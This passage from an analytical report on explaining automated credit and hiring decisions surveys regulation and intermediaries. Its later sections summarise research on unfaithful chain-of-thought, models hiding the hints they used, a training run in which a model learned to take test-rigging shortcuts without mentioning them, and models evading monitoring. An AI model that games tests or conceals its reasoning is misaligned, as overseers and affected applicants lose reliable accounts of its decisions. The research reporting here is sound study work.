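On these terms the waiver seems reasonable. A wrong block is usually easy to reverse, the bank soon learns whether the block was correct, and a detailed explanation could help criminals avoid detection. The case for the waiver is much weaker if the bank uses the same score to close accounts, because a customer can't undo that with a phone call.

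The monitoring condition would be harder to meet for a credit model. If a bank refuses 20,000 out of 100,000 applicants, it can eventually identify the bad loans among the other 80,000 by seeing who repaid. But it can't identify the applicants it was wrong to refuse, because it never lent to them and so can't see whether they would have repaid.

### Singapore's broader approach

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final AI guidelines on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS asks boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks and lets each institution adapt its controls to how it uses AI. The table compares the guidelines with the American guidance.

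| | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions covered | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | All financial institutions |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Excluded | Included |
| Models from suppliers | The bank should still validate and monitor them | The institution remains accountable for them |
| Start | April 2026 | October 2027, with some parts a year later |

The later parts matter most for explanation. The controls over a system's life cycle take effect in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. According to RegTech Analyst's *MAS unveils new AI risk management guidelines*, the November 2025 draft of these controls included fairness, transparency and explainability, in proportion to the risk of each use. That allows a bank to explain a chatbot less thoroughly than a lending model. But proportionality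 alone doesn't settle what happens when a high-risk model performs very well and nobody can explain it, which is the case Pérez-Cruz and colleagues address.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarize another option from international guidance for insurance supervisors, in which an insurer could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model. For example, the complex model might show that the traditional one underprices flood risk in certain areas, and staff could then add a readable rule to correct it. The insurer gets some of the benefit of complex AI without using an opaque model to set any customer's premium.

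### Who checks that an explanation is true?

Under all these rules, the bank produces its own explanations and has some freedom to choose flattering ones. Suppose a credit model deducts 20 points from every woman. If the comparison group contains only men, SHAP attributes a loss of 20 points to a female applicant's sex. If half the group are women, the figure falls to 10. If they are all women, it is zero, and her explanation no longer shows the discrimination, although the model hasn't changed.

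To deal with this, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) propose an independent intermediary in *Explaining Explainability*, a paper from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE in Frankfurt. A lender or scoring company would deposit its model, training data and documentation with the intermediary. The intermediary would then produce one kind of report for refused applicants and another for supervisors, neither of whom would need to see the code. Applicants would get a plain account of which factors counted most and what would have changed the result, with a warning about the method's limits. Supervisors would get a report on the whole model, including its most influential inputs and its performance for different demographic groups.

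The proposal responds to a gap in the CJEU's ruling on CK's credit score, which leaves disputes over trade secrets to an authority or court. Bauer and colleagues note that these bodies often lack the expertise to judge an explanation method. Procedures also differ between countries: in Austria, a data protection authority can examine a secret in private, while German civil courts can order the parties to keep it confidential but can't withhold it from the applicant suing.

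Some courts have asked for precise calculations anyway. In 2025 the Regional Court of Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to disclose how much weight each piece of data had and what the score would have been without it. An applicant can't easily check such figures, but an intermediary with a copy of the model could recalculate them.

It would also have to check that the copy matched the model the lender actually used, which it could do by rescoring a random sample of real applications. If the lender's score differed from the copy's in 2 per cent of cases, a sample of 200 would reveal at least one mismatch about 98 per cent of the time.

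### Costs and weaknesses of an intermediary

The intermediary would need secure data centers, powerful computers and specialists to review difficult cases. Bauer and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but they suggest pilot programs to test demand and prices. A shared service might help small lenders, which can't afford the explanation teams that large banks have. But it would also hold many companies' models and customer data in one place, making it an attractive target for hackers.

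A public agency would be more independent but could be slow and short of expertise. A private firm might work faster, but the companies it examined would pay its fees. In their follow-up, *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (2026), Bauer, Franke and colleagues recommend accrediting intermediaries before they start work. They would bar firms from certifying explanations of models they helped design, and have regulators look more closely at firms that depend on a few large clients. Even so, they warn that mandatory certification can become a mere license that companies buy because the law requires it, not because it shows good work.

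Data protection law creates another problem. If the intermediary handles personal data on the lender's behalf, it must follow the lender's instructions, which defeats the purpose of using an intermediary. It could instead share legal responsibility with the lender, but then both would take on more duties. The lender would still owe applicants its own explanation, and might face claims if that explanation differed from the intermediary's report.

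The intermediary also can't fix the explanation methods. It has less reason than the lender to pick a flattering comparison group, but it still has to pick one. Regulators could get part of the benefit more cheaply by prescribing the comparison group and auditing a sample of explanations each year. That seems a better first step than creating a new institution, which would be easier to justify if the audits found widespread cherry-picking.

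### Whom the safeguards protect

The strongest complaint about compensating safeguards is that they protect the bank more than the person it refuses. The American agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and treat models that affect larger portfolios as more important. Suppose a fault in a model makes a large bank refuse 500 people who would have repaid, and each loan would have earned the bank $300. The bank loses $150,000 in earnings, which it may never notice, while some of those people can't buy the car they need to get to work.

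Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that existing guidelines on model risk don't explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to affected customers. They want the guidelines to cover it because of the risk to the firm's reputation. But a lender's reputation is unlikely to suffer much if the people it refuses never find out why.

Supporters of the waiver can reply that better models also benefit customers, who suffer when a bank fails or misses a fraud. Bauer and colleagues note that lenders using complex models can extend credit to young people and recent migrants, whose short records count against them in simpler systems. A supervisor's waiver also leaves other laws in force, so an American lender would still have to give specific reasons under Regulation B, and a European one an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive.

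This reply is right about the law, but the law has to be enforced. The CFPB has cut back its enforcement, and a refused applicant can't tell whether the reasons she is given are accurate. Bank supervisors already have access to the models, so they could grant a waiver for credit decisions only if those reasons are accurate. They could also require the bank to lend to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse and see who repays. Some of the loans would fail, but the bank would have evidence about how often its model refuses people who would have repaid.

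Another option is to let an opaque model approve applicants but not refuse them. Suppose a readable model approves 75,000 out of 100,000 people, and a neural network rates 5,000 of the rest as likely to repay. The bank lends to all 80,000. It can truthfully tell each of the other 20,000 what would have gotten them approved by the readable model, though American law might also require it to explain why the neural network didn't approve them. The bank would have to check that the extra approvals didn't favor one group, and it couldn't turn away people whom only the neural network rates as risky.

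## Language models that write their own explanations

The credit, fraud and hiring models in earlier sections produce only a score, so their deployers need a second method to explain it. A large language model can write its own explanation. If an employer gives it a résumé and a job advertisement, it can within seconds recommend rejection and draft a letter with reasons tailored to the applicant.

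Language models change the argument about what a right to explanation would cost institutions. An employer can now send a personal page of reasons to 5,000 rejected applicants for a few dollars' worth of computing. Checking whether those pages are true costs far more. A law that only requires an explanation is therefore easy to satisfy with text that has little to do with the decision.

The system that writes the letter may not be the one that made the decision. Suppose an older scoring model rejects a job applicant and the employer asks a language model to explain why. If the employer supplies the factors that lowered the score, the language model can put them into plain English. If the employer supplies only the résumé and the result, the explanation will be a guess, though the letter will read just as well.

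### Reasons written before and after an answer

A language model produces text in small pieces, each of which depends on the text before it. Reasoning that it writes before answering, known as a chain of thought, can therefore influence the answer, while a justification that it writes afterward can't. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, but users often see only a summary.

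Even reasoning that a model writes before its answer may not affect that answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could often still reach the correct answer. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a mistake, the reasoning probably wasn't supporting it, though the model may have corrected the mistake without writing that down.

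Written reasoning should be most informative when a task is too hard to do without it. A model can screen a résumé without it because the document is short and the answer is yes or no, so the model can settle on an answer before writing anything.

### Hints that models used but didn't mention

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with a misleading cue. In one version, the prompt included worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The models often chose the answer the cue pointed to and wrote an argument for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the cued answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

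Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and R1's in 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a regulator shouldn't treat detail as evidence that an explanation is faithful.

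These figures probably make written reasoning look worse than it is on harder problems. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used hints that a model had to work through before it could use them, the reasoning almost always revealed the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used no planted hints and instead asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. A model that answers yes to both, with an argument each time, has made up at least one of the arguments to fit its answer. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13 per cent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on did it in only 0.04 per cent. The test detects only contradictions, so it would miss a model that always marked down one group and always gave the same excuse.

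Newer models may not be more open. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that comparison tested only one kind of hint. More recently, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information. That finding rests largely on tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring.

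### Race and gender in simulated hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested for the same gap in hiring. They gave language models résumés with names that suggested different races and genders and asked whom to interview. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate would remove any bias. Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

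The models favored women over men and Black applicants over white ones. They could also infer an applicant's background from clues such as the college attended, and nothing in their written reasoning indicated that this had affected the result.

If a model recommended 42 per cent of women and 30 per cent of equally qualified men for interview, about 120 of every 1,000 men would miss out on an interview because of their sex. Each could receive a polite, specific letter about his skills, which might describe his weaknesses accurately even though a woman with the same weaknesses would have been interviewed.

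*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favored women when assessing Japanese-style résumés for jobs in finance and health care. The preference persisted when the researchers told the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender. An employer could therefore truthfully tell applicants that it had instructed its software to ignore gender, yet the software could still favor women. Removing names should help more than telling a model to ignore them, but the finding about colleges suggests that it won't always be enough.

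### What happened when Google penalised the wording

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training mistake that shows how a model can become less open about what it does. Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which means earning a good grade without properly doing the task. For example, a model might rig a program to pass its tests without fixing the bug. Google accidentally applied the penalty to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well.

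Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts rose by 26 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

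If those features fairly measure the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. About 46 of the 126 went unmentioned, compared with 11 of the original 100. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less often. The figures don't show that it also caused the extra shortcuts. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

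The lesson for regulators is indirect, because legislators don't train models, and Google's penalty affected reasoning that came before the answer, whereas a rejection letter comes afterward. But developers will train models to write letters that lawyers and regulators accept, and an employer can produce a similar effect without training. Suppose a model mentions an applicant's career gap in 70 per cent of its draft letters, and the employer's software discards any draft that mentions it and generates another, up to a total of five. The share of letters that omit the gap will rise from 30 to about 83 per cent, although the model's decisions haven't changed.

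A law should therefore penalise companies for discriminating or giving false reasons, but not merely for having an awkward sentence in their records. If a model's reasoning mentions that an applicant may soon have children, investigators should treat this as evidence about the decision. Training the model to omit the sentence shouldn't count as a fix, and the company shouldn't be worse off than a competitor whose model discriminated without mentioning it. Lawmakers could also require developers to state in their model documentation whether they rewarded or penalised the content of a model's reasoning during training, so that deployers know how much weight to give that reasoning.

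### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes internally. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

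Translating internal activity into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a snapshot of another's activity in words, and a second to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards closer matches. The descriptions can reveal things the model never wrote, such as a user's gender where the context suggests it, or that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a situation as a test. But the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, and a description could contain errors and still allow most of the snapshot to be rebuilt.

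Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, but the need for them is growing because capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a research plan from the nonprofit Transluce, Steinhardt (2026) still leaves it to future tools to determine whether a model treats people differently once it infers their identity, and whether its reasoning merely rationalises an answer it had already chosen.

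A rejected applicant also needs to know whether her gender affected the decision. A tool might show that the model had detected that she was a woman, but almost any language model will do so when given the name Maria. Karvonen and Marks offer a way to test for an effect. They located the patterns of activity that correspond to race and gender and neutralised them while the model was running. If neutralising gender changes a recommendation, gender probably contributed to it. The method also worked as a remedy, cutting the gaps between groups to under 2.5 percentage points in their tests.

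An employer that rents a model from an outside company usually can't test the model's internal activity, because it sees only the inputs and outputs. A law shouldn't yet require companies to report on that activity, or let them rely on such a report as proof that a reason is true. Regulators could still ask developers to run these tests during an investigation and treat the results as leads to confirm by other means.

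### Changing the résumé

An employer can find, outside the model, most of what it needs to check a stated reason. Suppose a woman applies to be a warehouse supervisor. Her résumé shows four years managing a team of eight, followed by three years out of work. A language model recommends rejecting her, the recruiter agrees, and the model drafts a letter telling her that she has too little management experience.

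If that is the real reason, more management experience should improve her chances. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the employer runs each version of the résumé 100 times.

| Version of the résumé | Runs that recommend an interview |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 |
| Two more years managing people | 24 |
| No career gap | 65 |
| A man's name | 21 |

The difference between 20 and 24 could easily be chance, but the difference between 20 and 65 could not. The letter cites a factor that barely mattered and omits the one that did. The employer should also change more than one detail at a time, since a gap might count against women more than men.

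When nobody knows which details to change, software can remove one word at a time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, a study from the business software company Workday, measure the importance of word *w* as

*I*(*w*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) − *P*(*y* | *x* without *w*),

where *x* is the full text, *y* is the model's original answer and *P* is the probability it gives that answer. A 500-word résumé needs 501 queries. They then made small edits to the texts, such as typos and missing words, and checked whether the most important word stayed the same. It changed in about 47 per cent of cases for two older language models but only 8 per cent for the largest of the newer ones.

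That is encouraging, but the texts were film reviews and news stories, and a stable explanation can still be wrong. Removing one word at a time also misses information that appears twice. For example, if an applicant's name and her membership of a women's football club both reveal her sex, deleting only one of them may not change the result.

One could object that these tests show only how a model's output varies, not how the model works inside. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports that Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank raise this objection to existing tests of faithfulness. The objection matters for science, but much less for the applicant, who wants to know what would have changed the decision.

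The employer can test the letter-writing separately by telling the model that it rejected people it had recommended, and asking it to explain why. If those letters are as convincing as the ones for actual rejections, then a convincing letter isn't evidence that the reason it gives is the true one.

A law could require the employer to run changed-input tests on a random sample of its letters and on any letter whose reasons an applicant disputes. At one cent per run, testing the four versions in the table would cost $4 per applicant. Testing all 5,000 letters would cost $20,000, but testing a sample of 200 would cost $800. The law should also define when a letter fails, for instance when its main reason has no measurable effect on the recommendation. An employer with many failures would have to stop using the model to write reasons.

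### Keeping records of the decision

Nobody can rerun the test if the vendor has since replaced the model. The employer therefore needs to record the exact model version and settings, the instructions, the résumé as the software read it, the output, and any reasoning the model wrote. It should also record when the recruiter made the decision and what he had seen by then.

These records can settle some disputes without a theory of how the model works. They would show whether the software had lost a page of the résumé, or whether someone had asked for a letter about management experience after the decision. If the recruiter rejected the applicant for reasons of his own, tests on the model can't verify the letter, and a note he wrote at the time is much better evidence. The model's reasoning belongs in the file too, but only as a clue, because it often omits what influenced the model.

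The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Like Colorado's three-year rule, this requirement will help little if the records leave out what the model read and wrote. A law could specify what the records must contain and require companies to keep them until the deadline for a discrimination claim has passed. Vendors would have to keep retired models available for testing over the same period, or at least let an independent tester examine them before they become unavailable. Résumés contain a lot of personal information, so access to the records should be limited to people handling a complaint or an audit.

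### Auditing many decisions

The applicant's test found almost no effect from a man's name, but the model could still be biased. An average gap of five percentage points between men and women might not show up in one person's results. An auditor can look for such a gap by sending the model many identical résumés under different names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models this way. The method comes from a well-known field experiment in which economists sent American employers matching résumés under names that suggested different races.

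An audit needs enough résumés to detect small gaps. If the model recommends about 30 per cent of applicants, an audit with 200 résumés for each sex has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, so it could easily miss a five-point gap between the sexes. With 2,000 for each, the margin falls to about three points. The auditor should also use the employer's real instructions and job advertisements, because Karvonen and Marks found gaps in the models they tested only after adding such details.

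New York City's Local Law 144 already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. A law written for language models could set a minimum sample size, require realistic instructions, and require a new audit whenever the vendor changes the model or the employer substantially rewrites the prompt. It should also require a comparison of real outcomes, because tests with made-up résumés don't measure who applies or what recruiters do with the recommendations.

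Auditors could also compare the letters in bulk, as regulators could with credit refusals, to check whether employers often tell women they lack management experience while interviewing men who have no more of it.
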